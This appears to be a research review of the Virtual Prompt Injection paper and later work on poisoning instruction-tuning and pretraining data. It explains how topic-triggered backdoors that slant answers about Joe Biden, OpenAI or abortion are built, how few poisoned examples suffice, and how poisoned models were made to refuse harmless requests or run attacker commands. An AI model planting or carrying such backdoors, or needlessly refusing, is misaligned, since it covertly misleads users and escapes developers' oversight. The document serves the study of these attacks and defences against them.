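# Jun Yan's Virtual Prompt Injection paper and research on poisoned instruction-tuning data

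## What Virtual Prompt Injection is and what the paper found

Virtual Prompt Injection (VPI) is an attack on large language models through their training data. The attacker plants a small number of doctored examples, and the trained model then answers requests on one chosen topic as if the user had added an instruction that the attacker wrote. Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023) named the attack in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection* and tested it on a small open model.

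Jun Yan, the first of the nine authors, was then a doctoral student at the University of Southern California and did the work during an internship at Samsung Research America. Yan finished the doctorate in 2024 and is now a research scientist at Google. The preprint came out in July 2023, and the final version appeared in June 2024 at NAACL, a large computational linguistics conference.

### Instruction tuning, poisoning and backdoors

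A language model is first trained to predict text from a very large body of writing. This pretraining teaches it language and many facts, but it may well still respond to a question with more questions. Developers then make it usable as an assistant through instruction tuning, in which they train it on pairs of instructions and good responses until it follows instructions that were not in its training data.

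In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) showed how cheap this step can be. The Stanford group started with 175 human-written pairs, had OpenAI's text-davinci-003 write 52,000 similar ones, and trained Meta's LLaMA 7B, a model with seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), on the result. The data cost less than $500 and the training less than $100. A stronger model that writes the responses, as text-davinci-003 did here, is called a teacher model. The procedure doesn't require anyone to read all 52,000 examples.

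The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data. It lists instruction tuning among the stages at risk, since developers may draw the data for it from many contributors. Poisoned data can do general damage, or it can install a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a trigger is present in the input.

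In older attacks on text classifiers, the trigger was usually a rare word and the hidden behaviour was a wrong label. Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, call such triggers syntactic and distinguish them from semantic triggers, which depend on the meaning of a request. A rare word has no effect until someone types it, and usually only the attacker knows it. VPI uses a semantic trigger, such as a question about a well-known politician, which users can supply without knowing that a trigger exists.

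Yan and colleagues concede that "backdoor" is a loose name for VPI. They say it is strictly a targeted poisoning attack, because its trigger is the subject of the request rather than a foreign pattern in the text.

### The definition and the threat model

The attacker chooses a trigger scenario and a virtual prompt, both in ordinary language. The trigger scenario is a class of requests, such as "discussing Joe Biden", which the attacker describes because nobody could list every request in it. The virtual prompt is the instruction the attacker wants the model to follow for those requests, such as "Describe Joe Biden negatively."

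Write X_t for the set of requests that fit the trigger scenario, p for the virtual prompt, x for a user's request and M for the poisoned model, and let ⊕ mean joining two texts end to end. The behaviour the attacker wants is then:

- M(x) = response to x ⊕ p, if x is in X_t
- M(x) = response to x, otherwise

(The printed formula has X, the set of all requests, in place of X_t. The explanation beneath it makes sense only with X_t.)

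If a user asks a poisoned model to analyze Joe Biden's health care plan, the model is meant to answer as though the request had ended with an instruction to describe Biden negatively. In the paper's example, it calls the plan ambitious but short on detail. A user who asks about Donald Trump's plan gets an ordinary answer.

Despite its name, VPI works differently from ordinary prompt injection, which requires the attacker's text to enter the input while the model is in use. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types instructions meant to override those of the application's developer. In indirect prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in a document or web page that the model will later read. Someone who inspects the input has a chance of finding either kind. VPI leaves the input clean, and it affects ordinary users asking ordinary questions, who far outnumber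 those who set out to abuse a model.

The threat model, meaning the assumptions about who can do what, is modest. The developer and the users are honest. The attacker can get a small amount of data into the instruction-tuning set, for example by publishing a data set or working as an annotator, but cannot control the training algorithm or the running model. Yan and colleagues mention one variant in which the developer is the attacker. Such a developer might prefer VPI to putting secret instructions in the prompt, because users sometimes extract them and reviewers can read logs.

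### How the poisoned examples teach an instruction they do not contain

The attacker builds the poisoned data in three steps. First, the attacker collects varied requests on the topic. Yan and colleagues had ChatGPT write theirs, using Alpaca's procedure for generating instructions with the added requirement that each one concern Biden. Second, a teacher model answers every request with the virtual prompt attached. Yan and colleagues used text-davinci-003, as the Alpaca group had, and its answers were relevant, fluent and slanted. Third, the attacker removes the virtual prompt and pairs each original request with its slanted answer, so the finished data contains neither the virtual prompt nor any description of the trigger scenario.

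A model can learn an instruction it never sees because training adjusts its parameters to make the answers in the training data more probable given their requests. A single unfavourable answer about Biden and health care could pass for an opinion about health care. Across hundreds of examples, however, the subject moves on to gun laws and foreign policy while Biden and the disapproval stay constant, and a general habit of answering Biden questions as if p were attached accounts for all of them. The model learns ordinary behaviour on other questions from the clean examples, which make up nearly the whole training set. On their project page, the authors likewise attribute general skill to the clean data and the VPI behaviour to the poisoned data. Their evidence for this account is behavioural, as they did not look inside the network.

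### Results with 1% of the data poisoned

For the main experiment, Yan and colleagues replaced 520 of Alpaca's 52,000 examples (1%) with poisoned ones and trained Alpaca 7B on the mixture. They ran a separate attack for each topic. The virtual prompt was milder than the textbook example and asked for a subtly more negative tone towards the topic, where appropriate.

They then gave the model 200 new requests on the topic. ChatGPT had written these too, and the authors removed any that were worded much like the training requests. ChatGPT also rated each answer's sentiment towards the topic from −5 to +5, and scores below zero counted as negative. For comparison, the authors tested explicit injection, which openly adds the virtual prompt to the input, on both clean Alpaca and the teacher model. The table gives the share of negative answers.

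| Model and condition | Joe Biden | OpenAI | Abortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Alpaca 7B | 0.0% | 6.0% | 10.0% |
| Clean Alpaca 7B, explicit injection | 11.0% | 21.0% | 25.5% |
| Alpaca 7B poisoned with VPI | 44.5% | 72.0% | 32.0% |
| Teacher model, explicit injection | 44.0% | 76.5% | 34.0% |

The hidden instruction worked better than the same instruction added openly to the prompt. Alpaca 7B is a weak model and carries out an added instruction poorly, whereas the poisoned examples show it how a stronger teacher model carried out the same instruction. Yan and his coauthors therefore treat the teacher's results under explicit injection as the upper bound, and on each topic VPI came within five points of that bound or slightly passed it.

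In a control run, the authors added the same Biden requests with honest answers, and only 0.5% of the model's answers were negative, so extra training on the topic does not produce the slant. AutoPoison, another 2023 method, applies the attacker's instruction to requests on any subject and had a weaker effect on all three topics.

Even so, more than half of the answers about Biden were not negative. Some of the test requests asked for a plain fact or for Biden's achievements, and a negative answer to those would have been visibly bad. The authors suspect that the gap between topics comes from pretraining. The web has decades of argument about abortion and rather little about OpenAI, and a thinly covered subject should be easier to override. The results for positive steering fit this explanation only partly. Positive answers on abortion rose from 35.5% to 73.0%, a larger change than negative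 steering produced on the same topic. Positive answers on Biden and OpenAI had little room to rise, because clean Alpaca already answered positively more than 80% of the time, and they ended at 93% and 97%.

The slant is mild. When asked about Biden's stance on preventing gun violence, clean Alpaca listed policies such as universal background checks and called Biden a strong supporter of prevention. ChatGPT scored this answer +4. The negatively steered model named several of the same policies but added that many critics find them insufficient and think Biden has done too little. ChatGPT scored that answer −2. After reading such responses, the authors judged that the bias would be hard for a person to spot without consulting other sources, but they did not run a study with readers to confirm this.

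GPT-4 rated the quality of the answers from 1 to 10. On the Biden requests, it gave clean Alpaca 7.3 and the poisoned model 5.3. The teacher's score fell by about as much, from 7.8 to 5.7, when the researchers explicitly told it to be negative. This suggests that one-sidedness lowers the rating and that poisoning does no further harm to the model's competence. On 218 general requests, the poisoned model scored 5.0 and the clean one 5.1, so a developer who ran only a general test would see no reason for concern.

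### How far the effect spread

An attacker who wants to stay hidden needs the slant to affect only the target topic. Yan and colleagues tested this on nine related subjects for each target, again using 200 ChatGPT-written requests for each subject. With Biden as the target, negative answers about Kamala Harris rose from 0% to 1.5%, or about three answers in 200, and those about Donald Trump rose from 35.5% to 36.0%. Clean Alpaca was already far more critical of Trump than of Biden. The largest spillover in the 27 comparisons came with OpenAI as the target, when negative answers about DeepMind, a rival AI laboratory, rose by 5.3 percentage points. Answers about subjects closer to the target tended to change slightly more, but nearly all the changes are small enough to be noise.

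A second kind of attack also worked, but less well. Its trigger scenario was writing Python code, and its virtual prompt told the model to insert a line that prints a harmless marker string. The marker appeared in 39.6% of the poisoned model's answers to 164 programming problems and in none of the clean model's. It appeared in 3.0% of the poisoned model's answers to Java problems. Poisoning did not reduce the number of problems the model solved. The teacher under explicit injection inserted the marker in 95.7% of its answers, so VPI fell much further short of its upper bound than it had with sentiment. The authors suggest several possible reasons, including that the marker could go anywhere in the program and was unrelated to the task, which gave the model no stable pattern to learn.

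The definition also covers harmless virtual prompts. The authors used the method to make Alpaca reason step by step on school mathematics problems without being asked, and its accuracy on a test of 1,319 problems rose from 5.5% to 15.5%. Clean Alpaca reached only 8.6% when explicitly asked to reason step by step. But the added examples contained worked solutions to similar problems, so part of the gain probably comes from practice at reasoning.

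### Limits that the authors state

Yan and colleagues tested only three topics for sentiment and one insertion into code. They expect a complicated virtual prompt or a vaguely defined trigger scenario to be harder to teach a model, but did not study this systematically. The gap between the sentiment and code results shows that the attack's success depends heavily on the setting.

The models were small and are far behind current systems. Full fine-tuning covered only the 7B and 13B versions of Alpaca, while larger versions used a less resource-intensive training method. Later work has moved to newer models. *Phantom Transfer* (2026), for example, uses a different kind of poison in the same 52,000-example Alpaca set to steer sentiment in GPT-4.1 and other models.

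Yan and his colleagues also caution that their measurements may not carry over to other settings. Searching for a fixed string in code is exact, but the sentiment figures depend on ratings by ChatGPT, which also wrote the test requests. Because any score below zero counts as negative, the 44.5% for Biden measures how often the model's responses were negative, not how negative they were.

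## How VPI differs from the other attacks of 2023, and how later papers use it

Four groups posted papers on poisoned instruction-tuning data between May and July 2023, and the VPI paper was the last. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) used a phrase as the trigger. *Instructions as Backdoors* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2023) used the wording of a task instruction. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (Shu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used no trigger. Yan and colleagues compared its method, AutoPoison, with VPI.

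| Paper | What sets the behaviour off | What the model then does | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | A phrase in the input, such as "James Bond" | Chooses the wrong label or produces broken text | Tk-Instruct, 770M to 11B |
| Xu and colleagues | One particular task instruction | Gives the label or text the attacker chose | FLAN-T5, GPT-2 and Llama 2, up to 70B |
| Shu and colleagues | Nothing specific; any request may do it | Mentions a brand, or refuses a harmless request | OPT, 350M to 6.7B; Llama and Llama 2, 7B |
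| Yan and colleagues | A topic or a kind of task | Answers as if the attacker's instruction were in the request | Alpaca, 7B to 65B |

### Phrases and instructions as triggers

Wan and colleagues considered a developer who accepts training examples from the public. The attacker contributes examples containing a chosen phrase, and the trained model then makes errors on any text containing it. They worked with Tk-Instruct, a family of models that learn many language tasks from written definitions. In the main experiment, the model had to make judgements, such as whether a review is positive or a comment is toxic, and they tried to make it label any text that mentions James Bond as positive.

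Wan and colleagues looked for poisoned examples that would work better than simple praise of James Bond. To find them, they considered a much simpler model, which adds up a weight for each word or phrase in a text. Suppose a training example is labeled "positive" and contains the trigger phrase n times, and the model gives it a probability p of being positive. One training step then raises the phrase's weight in proportion to n(1 − p). An example therefore has the largest effect when it repeats the phrase many times and the model classifies it as negative despite its label.

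The researchers took sentences from existing data sets and replaced the names in them with the trigger phrase. They ranked a sentence higher if it contained more mentions of the phrase and if an instruction-tuned model gave its positive label a lower probability. A warm sentence about James Bond ranks low because the model already rates it as positive. "The new James Bond somehow pairs James Bond with James Bond?" is much more useful to the attacker because it contains three mentions and the model gave it only a 22% chance of being positive.

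For dirty-label poison, the attacker takes hostile sentences and labels them positive. For clean-label poison, the label must be correct, which in practice leaves only barely positive sentences. Wan and colleagues poisoned five of their ten training data sets and tested the models on thirteen others, using negative texts with the phrase inserted. With enough dirty-label examples, the 3-billion- and 11-billion-parameter models misclassified nearly 100% of these texts on average. With 100 poisoned examples, the misclassification rate was 92.8% for dirty-label poison and 55.6% for clean-label.

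Ranking the examples helped less consistently than the theory suggests. In a separate comparison with 100 dirty-label examples, ranking did worse than random choice on the sentiment tests (69.2% against 83.8%) but much better on the toxicity tests (70.7% against 37.7%). Both scores for the ranked examples are well below 92.8%. Wan and colleagues note elsewhere that results varied between training runs.

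They also tried to make a model fail at every task when the phrase appeared. The poisoned answers consisted only of the phrase, and scores on unfamiliar tasks fell by 39.3 points on average. The models often returned a single character instead of repeating the phrase. The attack was much stronger when the poisoned examples covered more tasks. With 756 poisoned examples in only two tasks, the score fell by 10.6 points, barely more than the 8.1 points that a clean model lost from the swapped names. With the same number spread over 36 tasks, it fell by at least 42.9 points.

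VPI is easy to confuse with the attack by Wan and colleagues because both papers use Joe Biden as an example. In their attack, a model struggles to translate or summarize a text containing the name. A user who asks for a summary and gets two characters will know that something is wrong, whereas VPI's slanted answers look normal.

The difference between a phrase and a topic is less clear in the experiments than in the definitions. Requests about Biden presumably almost all contain his name, and Yan and colleagues report no test on requests that refer to him without using it, so their model may have learned to react to the name. The Python attack is better evidence for a trigger without a fixed phrase, because its test problems asked the model to complete code, a different format from the training requests.

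Xu and colleagues put the trigger in the task instruction, while most earlier attacks altered the text to be labeled. Each example in their data has an instruction, a text and a label. They replaced the instruction in a small share of the examples with another plausible one written by ChatGPT, and left the texts and labels unchanged. A model trained on this data gives the attacker's chosen label for almost any text that follows that instruction.

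On FLAN-T5, this attack worked in 95.4% of cases, averaged over four data sets covering film reviews, hate speech, emotions in tweets and types of question. Accuracy with ordinary instructions hardly changed. Of five attacks that alter the text instead, the best was BITE, an earlier method by Jun Yan and two co-authors, which averaged 46.0%. Xu and colleagues suggest that instruction-tuned models are influenced more by instructions than by the accompanying text. Even using an irrelevant sentence about applying for a PhD as the instruction worked 80.4% of the time. Replacing one word of the instruction with a synonym worked only 12.4% of the time, probably because the altered instruction was too close to the original.

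The behavior also carried over to 15 data sets the researchers had not poisoned. A model that had learned to answer "yes" about film reviews could give the same answer when asked whether one sentence follows from another. But this attack requires somebody to use the poisoned instruction, whereas ordinary questions trigger VPI. Xu and colleagues give the example of an attacker who uses a poisoned instruction to get hateful text past a detector.

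### AutoPoison and the comparison with VPI

AutoPoison makes its examples the same way VPI does, except that it takes requests from an existing data set regardless of subject. Yan and colleagues therefore class it as "indiscriminate poisoning", in contrast to VPI's targeted poisoning.

Shu and colleagues tested two behaviours. In the first, the model works the name McDonald's into its answers. One poisoned model, for example, put McDonald's at the top of a list of Sweden's most famous companies. In the second, which they call over-refusal, the model declines harmless requests and gives a plausible reason. Asked which US state is the largest, one model replied that it had no access to real-time information. They trained OPT models on 52,000 examples, poisoning between 1% and 10% of them, and tested the models on about 15,000 human-written requests from a different data set. The models mentioned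 McDonald's more often as the share of poisoned examples rose.

The attack also worked with an invented brand and with a link to a YouTube video. The model seemed to have learned what such links are for, and offered the link as a recipe or as help with planning a date.

The quality of the text barely changed. Shu and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower when another language model can predict the text more easily. For the largest OPT model, it rose from 2.55 to 2.78 with 10% brand-name poison, and a score for how well answers matched their requests fell from 0.68 to 0.66. They also found no loss of general knowledge on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, but this is weak evidence because the clean 1.3-billion-parameter model was already close to guessing, scoring 25.4% on questions with four options.

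Shu and colleagues use a looser standard for clean-label poison than Wan and colleagues do. Open-ended questions have no single right answer, so they require only that a poisoned response be meaningful and grammatical. A needless refusal meets this standard even though it isn't a good answer. GPT-4 graded sample responses out of ten, and clean responses averaged 8.07, those naming a brand 7.95 and refusals 4.36.

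Yan and colleagues compared AutoPoison with VPI in their own setting, using the same teacher model, virtual prompts and number of poisoned examples. AutoPoison produced negative answers to 10.5% of the requests about Biden, compared with 44.5% for VPI. The rates were 34.5% and 72.0% for OpenAI, and 22.0% and 32.0% for abortion. In the Python attack, the model poisoned with AutoPoison never inserted the marker.

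These numbers do not show that VPI is the better technique. AutoPoison drew its requests at random from the Alpaca data, where only 7 of 52,002 instructions mention Biden. A sample of 520 would contain about 0.07 of these on average, and roughly 13 samples in 14 would contain none, so the AutoPoison model was probably never trained on a slanted answer to a question about Biden. Alpaca has 131 Python instructions, but a sample of 520 would still contain only one or two on average.

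Yan and colleagues similarly credit VPI's advantage to its on-topic examples. An attacker who gave AutoPoison on-topic requests would be carrying out VPI. The two methods also had different aims, and Yan and colleagues did not run the reverse test of whether VPI could get a brand name into answers on any subject.

It is more surprising that AutoPoison had any effect on answers about Biden, since clean Alpaca gave no negative ones. Yan and colleagues don't explain this. Perhaps the teacher model, told to be negative about Biden, sometimes took a negative tone or mentioned him in answers to unrelated questions.

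### What later papers mean by VPI

By 2025, surveys of attacks on language models routinely covered VPI. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) cites all four papers from 2023. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) lists VPI with AutoPoison among the attacks on instruction tuning and mentions the sentiment and code experiments. In 2026, Das and colleagues called VPI the state of the art among attacks with semantic triggers.

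Later papers do not always describe VPI accurately. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) correctly explains how the poisoned data is constructed, but its summary describes the virtual prompt as joined to the user's instructions "without the need for explicit triggers". A reader could easily mistake this for explicit injection.

*TextCloak* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different problem, how to rewrite text before publication so that models trained on it without permission learn badly. It cites VPI as evidence that a few examples can have a large effect, and calls the attack "soft prompt injection". The name is unfortunate because VPI doesn't involve a soft prompt, which in machine learning usually means a list of numbers that training produces and that the model receives in place of words.

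*BackdoorLLM* (2024), a benchmark that compares backdoor attacks and defences on Llama 2 and Mistral models, makes a more serious change. Its version of VPI adds the words "Discussing OpenAI" to the start of each poisoned instruction as a literal trigger phrase. Yan and colleagues used those words only to describe the requests they wanted to affect.

This makes it a different attack, because a question about bread would now trigger it if it began with those two words, and an ordinary question about OpenAI would not. Honest users are unlikely to type the phrase, so the attack loses its main advantage. It also becomes easier to find, because a defender can look for a string that recurs alongside odd answers. In the same benchmark, the BadNets attack inserts the word "BadMagic" at a random position. The triggers of BadNets and this version of VPI differ only in their wording and position.

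Success on the *BackdoorLLM* version therefore shows that a defence works against a fixed phrase, but it may not work against a topic. Das and colleagues keep the original topic trigger, so their experiments bear more directly on the attack that Yan and colleagues described. When a defence paper reports results on "VPI", readers need to check which version was used.

### Poisoning a whole task

*PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026) studies poisoning without a trigger phrase on much newer models. The attacker picks a task, such as writing a poem from a title, and wants the model to include a chosen item, such as a country or a year, whenever it does that task. The model should behave normally on other tasks. VPI's Python attack had the same structure, although *PoisonForge* does not cite the VPI paper.

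They added 10 poisoned examples to 1,000 clean ones, or about 1%, and trained 12 open-weight models with between 2 and 32 billion parameters. With the best configuration for the attacker, 11 of the 12 models included the item in more than 70% of their poems. Averaged over all models and 16 configurations, the rate was 38.8%, and on two story-writing tasks it was 22.0% and 12.3%.

When the attacker wanted one fixed word or name, mentioning it five times in each poisoned example gave a success rate of 57.7%, against 26.0% for a single mention. With one mention, the rate fell from 33.7% for answers of 100 words to 11.4% for answers of 1,000 words. Sun and colleagues think the inserted item makes up too little of a long answer for the model to learn it well. They got much higher rates for years and places when they put the item near the beginning.

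The attack rarely affected other tasks, where the item appeared in 0.47% of answers on average. For two of the models, however, the average was above 1%.

The training method mattered most. Most of the experiments used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs less computation because it leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small set of added ones. The average success rate was 43.1% with LoRA and 4.7% when the researchers updated the whole model. They argue that LoRA concentrates the effect of the poison, but they also used a learning rate ten times higher with LoRA, which means larger adjustments at each step and could account for part of the gap. Full fine-tuning is not necessarily safe either, since Yan and colleagues obtained their main results with it, using 520 poisoned examples instead of 10.

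*PoisonForge* also provides some of the best evidence that a model can work out an instruction it has never seen. In some configurations, the attacker wanted the model to mention any item from a category. The ten poisoned examples for years contained only seven different years, but the trained models used 39 on average, and 82% of the years in their output had not appeared in the poison. They had evidently learned something like "mention a year". This largely failed with people's names. The models used between four and nine names, mostly repeating two or three from the poisoned examples, and the success rate was 12.7% even with five mentions in each example. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the category, since years form a small and orderly set and names do not.

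## How much poison is needed and whether the behaviour lasts

The main VPI experiment used 520 poisoned examples, but far fewer were enough to change the model's answers. When Yan and colleagues put 26 poisoned examples about Joe Biden among the 52,000 training examples (0.05%), 26% of Alpaca 7B's answers about Biden were negative, compared with none from the clean model. The share rose to 40% with 52 poisoned examples (0.1%) and 44.5% with 520 (1%), and doubling that number made no further difference. The authors say the effect levels off at 1%, although an appendix gives the same 44.5% for 0.5%.

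The Python attack needed more poison. The marker string began to appear at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, or about 260 examples, and became more frequent as the rate rose to 2%. The amount of poison that works for one virtual prompt is therefore a poor predictor of the amount needed for another.

### Counts and percentages

Wan and colleagues report that 100 poisoned examples can be enough for an attack with a trigger phrase. They drew only about 500 examples from each of ten data sets, so the 100 made up roughly 2% of the training data. That share is about 40 times VPI's smallest dose, although the number of examples is much closer to VPI's 26 or 52.

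The models also saw the poison a different number of times, because Yan and colleagues trained Alpaca 7B for three passes over its data and Wan and colleagues trained theirs for ten. In the phrase attack, the 3-billion-parameter model misclassified 21.4% of the test texts after two passes and 92.8% after ten. With clean-label poison, the misclassification rate rose from 55.6% with 100 poisoned examples to 71.6% with 200 and 77.6% with 400.

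If an attack's success depends mainly on the percentage of training examples that are poisoned, doubling the clean data roughly halves that percentage, and the huge training sets of large models protect their developers. If it depends mainly on the number of poisoned examples, adding clean data gives no protection, and a larger data set gives an attacker more places to hide the same few examples.

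*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this in pretraining. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Half of the models, spread over all four sizes, received about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a standard ratio for pretraining, so the largest trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The other half, all at the two smaller sizes, received half or double the standard amount. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data, meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger string and normal text otherwise.

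The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is closer to VPI. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. When they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the number of poisoned examples still largely determined whether the attack succeeded. Results were similar with GPT-3.5-turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

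Some attacks need more than 250 poisoned documents. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) attempted a harder attack. They tried to make a command-line agent run an attacker's command when it met a trigger, even after the developer had trained the model further on clean data. With 250 documents, the attack failed completely in models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters.

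The same number of poisoned documents also gave different results in their experiments. With 50,000 documents and a rare string as the trigger, the 1.7-billion-parameter model produced the command on 20.8% of test prompts, while the 4-billion-parameter model, which had trained on two and a half times as much text, did so on 0.8%. These were single runs, and results in this study varied a lot from run to run, so the gap may be partly chance. So far, the finding that the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant comes from tests of simple behaviours, mostly measured right after the poisoned training.

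### Whether larger models are easier to poison

Yan and colleagues found no consistent effect of model size when they fine-tuned whole models. Increasing the size from 7 to 13 billion parameters changed the sentiment results little and weakened the Python attack. They also trained the larger model for more passes at a lower learning rate, so size was not the only difference.

With LoRA, which needs less computation, Yan's team could train models with up to 65 billion parameters. The table gives the share of negative answers after 1% poisoning, with the clean model's share in brackets.

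| Model size | Joe Biden | OpenAI | Abortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 33.0% (1.5%) | 61.0% (3.0%) | 16.0% (12.5%) |
| 13B | 35.5% (1.5%) | 56.5% (4.5%) | 16.5% (14.0%) |
| 30B | 39.0% (1.0%) | 65.5% (5.0%) | 21.0% (11.5%) |
| 65B | 40.5% (0.5%) | 72.5% (5.5%) | 28.0% (15.5%) |

The attack affected the largest model most on all three topics. On abortion, it barely worked at 7 billion parameters but added 12.5 percentage points at 65 billion.

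In the phrase attacks by Wan and colleagues, the effect of model size depended on the attack's aim. When the attack aimed to make the model label texts as positive, the 3-billion-parameter model had more than twice the misclassification rate of the 770-million-parameter one. When it aimed to break every task, the smallest model lost 36.9 points on average and the 11-billion-parameter model lost 25.0. In *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning*, Shu and colleagues found that larger OPT models more readily learned to mention McDonald's. But Llama 2 resisted better than the original Llama when 5% or less of the data was poisoned, although both models had 7 billion parameters, so pretraining evidently matters as well as size.

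In most of these results, larger models are better than smaller ones at picking up a behaviour that makes sense as a response, such as a slanted opinion or a brand mention, but they seem to resist one that looks like noise. Yan and colleagues offer this explanation for the Python marker, which has nothing to do with the programming task. The gibberish attack by Souly and colleagues is an exception, since it worked about equally well at all model sizes. None of these results suggests that a developer can rely on model size as a defence.

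### What the surrounding clean data do

Clean data can weaken a planted behaviour, leave it unchanged or, in some conditions, make it appear. Yan and colleagues held the poison at 0.5% of the training set and added increasing amounts of clean data on the attacked topic, either Biden or Python programming.

| Clean examples on the topic, as a share of the training set | Negative answers about Biden | Answers with the Python marker |
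|---|---|---|
| 0% | 44.5% | 29.3% |
| 0.25% | 29.0% | 17.1% |
| 0.5% | 21.5% | 14.0% |
| 0.75% | 14.5% | 5.5% |
| 1% | 13.0% | 1.2% |

Alpaca's own Python examples already make up 0.25% of the set, so the second row is the ordinary result for the Python attack. The authors removed those examples to get the first row. Part of the reason the Python attack needed more poison than the Biden attack may be that Alpaca already contained clean examples that counteract it.

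As the authors point out, a developer using this defence can easily add clean code in the popular programming languages, but cannot cover every subject on which someone might want to slant a model.

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that clean data can also have the opposite effect. In one experiment, they told a teacher model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A student model that starts from the same network as its teacher can sometimes pick up the teacher's traits from such data, an effect known as subliminal learning.

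Training the student on 5,000 of these lists alone did not produce the behaviour, even when the training was extended. The researchers then added 100,000 clean lists, which the same model had written for other users without the German instruction. After training on this mix, the student answered in German for 72.0% of ordinary questions that mentioned Michael and for none that mentioned other names.

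The result does not depend on subliminal learning. In another experiment, a user called Michael received obsolete bird names in the poisoned examples, and the trait was answering as if it were the nineteenth century. With 600 poisoned examples, Qwen3-8B showed the trait in 8.1% of its answers to Michael. This rose to 71.9% after the addition of 20,000 clean examples in which other users received current bird names.

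The clean data had to resemble the poisoned data. Replacing the clean number lists or bird names with general instruction data produced no such effect. In a third experiment, on misaligned answers, Alpaca's data raised the rate from 6.7% to 9.7%, but closely matched clean data raised it to 15.7%.

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a small regression model. Every poisoned example has two features, the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name Michael). Since the two always occur together, the data don't show which one goes with German. Training tends to produce the association that needs the smallest change to the model. Here that is the association with the task, which makes up most of the example, while the trigger is a single word. The student then associates German with number lists, which has no visible effect when someone asks it for a story. Clean number lists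 rule out the task as the explanation, so the association moves to the name.

In symbols, let n_p be the number of poisoned examples and n_c the number of clean ones, and let q run from 0 to 1 according to how closely the clean tasks resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c measure the model's resistance to associating the trait with the task and with the trigger, and a is much smaller than c. The share of the trait that appears when the trigger occurs in an ordinary question is:

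- L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

With a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is about 0.03 for 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, and about 0.76 when 100,000 closely matched clean examples are added. Clarke and colleagues chose these constants for illustration, so the closeness of 0.76 to the measured 72.0% is not independent evidence for the formula. The formula also fails in one respect, since one of their models learned the German trait from 50,000 poisoned examples alone.

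The VPI result doesn't contradict the dilution experiments, because the two used different kinds of clean data. The clean examples in the dilution experiments lacked the trigger. Those added in the VPI experiment contained it, because they were about Biden, and they gave the model examples of text that mentions him without disapproval.

The formula has no term for such examples, but the same regression can include them. If there are m of them, and both the poison and the trigger-free clean data are plentiful, L is roughly n_p/(n_p + m), the poisoned share of the examples on the topic. Multiplying the 44.5% for Biden by this share gives predictions of 29.7%, 22.3%, 17.8% and 14.8% for the four clean doses. Yan and colleagues measured 29.0%, 21.5%, 14.5% and 13.0%. The predictions are surprisingly close for a two-feature model, but the fit is worse for the Python attack, where the prediction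 at the highest clean dose is 9.8% and the measured figure was 1.2%.

*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) more directly tests the effect of clean examples that carry the trigger. It studies inoculation prompting, in which developers take training examples that show an unwanted behaviour and add an instruction asking for that behaviour, hoping the model will behave well without the instruction. The instruction can then become a trigger. Replacing up to half of the unwanted answers under that instruction with clean ones weakened the triggered behaviour in every set-up. But each replacement also removed a bad example, so some of the weakening may come from the smaller amount of poison.

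The distinction may also help explain why the number of poisoned samples needed stayed constant in Souly and colleagues' experiments. A commenter on the LessWrong post *phantom transfer and the basic science of data poisoning* argues that ordinary data "push back" against poison that changes sentiment, but not against a backdoor whose trigger they never contain. The commenter offers no experiment, but the argument is consistent with the regression. Souly and colleagues used artificial trigger strings, which would rarely appear in added clean data. A topic such as Biden does appear in ordinary data, so a VPI attacker may well need more poison as the clean data grow.

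For a developer, the type of clean data therefore matters more than the amount. Honest examples about Biden should weaken an attack on Biden. Honest examples about only other politicians might strengthen it, since that kind of contrast strengthened the trigger in the dilution study, but neither paper tested this for VPI. The study also shows that training a model on a suspicious batch alone can fail to reveal a problem. The 5,000 number lists would have passed such a test with 0% German answers.

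### Whether the behaviour survives later training

Yan and colleagues tested their models right after instruction tuning. Commercial developers usually continue with preference training, in which the model learns from judgements about which of two answers is better, and with reinforcement learning, in which it learns from scores on its own attempts. The VPI paper gives no evidence on whether the slant would survive either kind of training.

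"Sleeper Agents" (2024), Anthropic's paper and the best-known work on persistence, found that standard safety training could fail to remove a backdoor, according to both Souly and colleagues and Hu and colleagues. The researchers planted the backdoor on purpose, so the result is evidence about how long a backdoor can last, but not about whether an outsider could poison the data.

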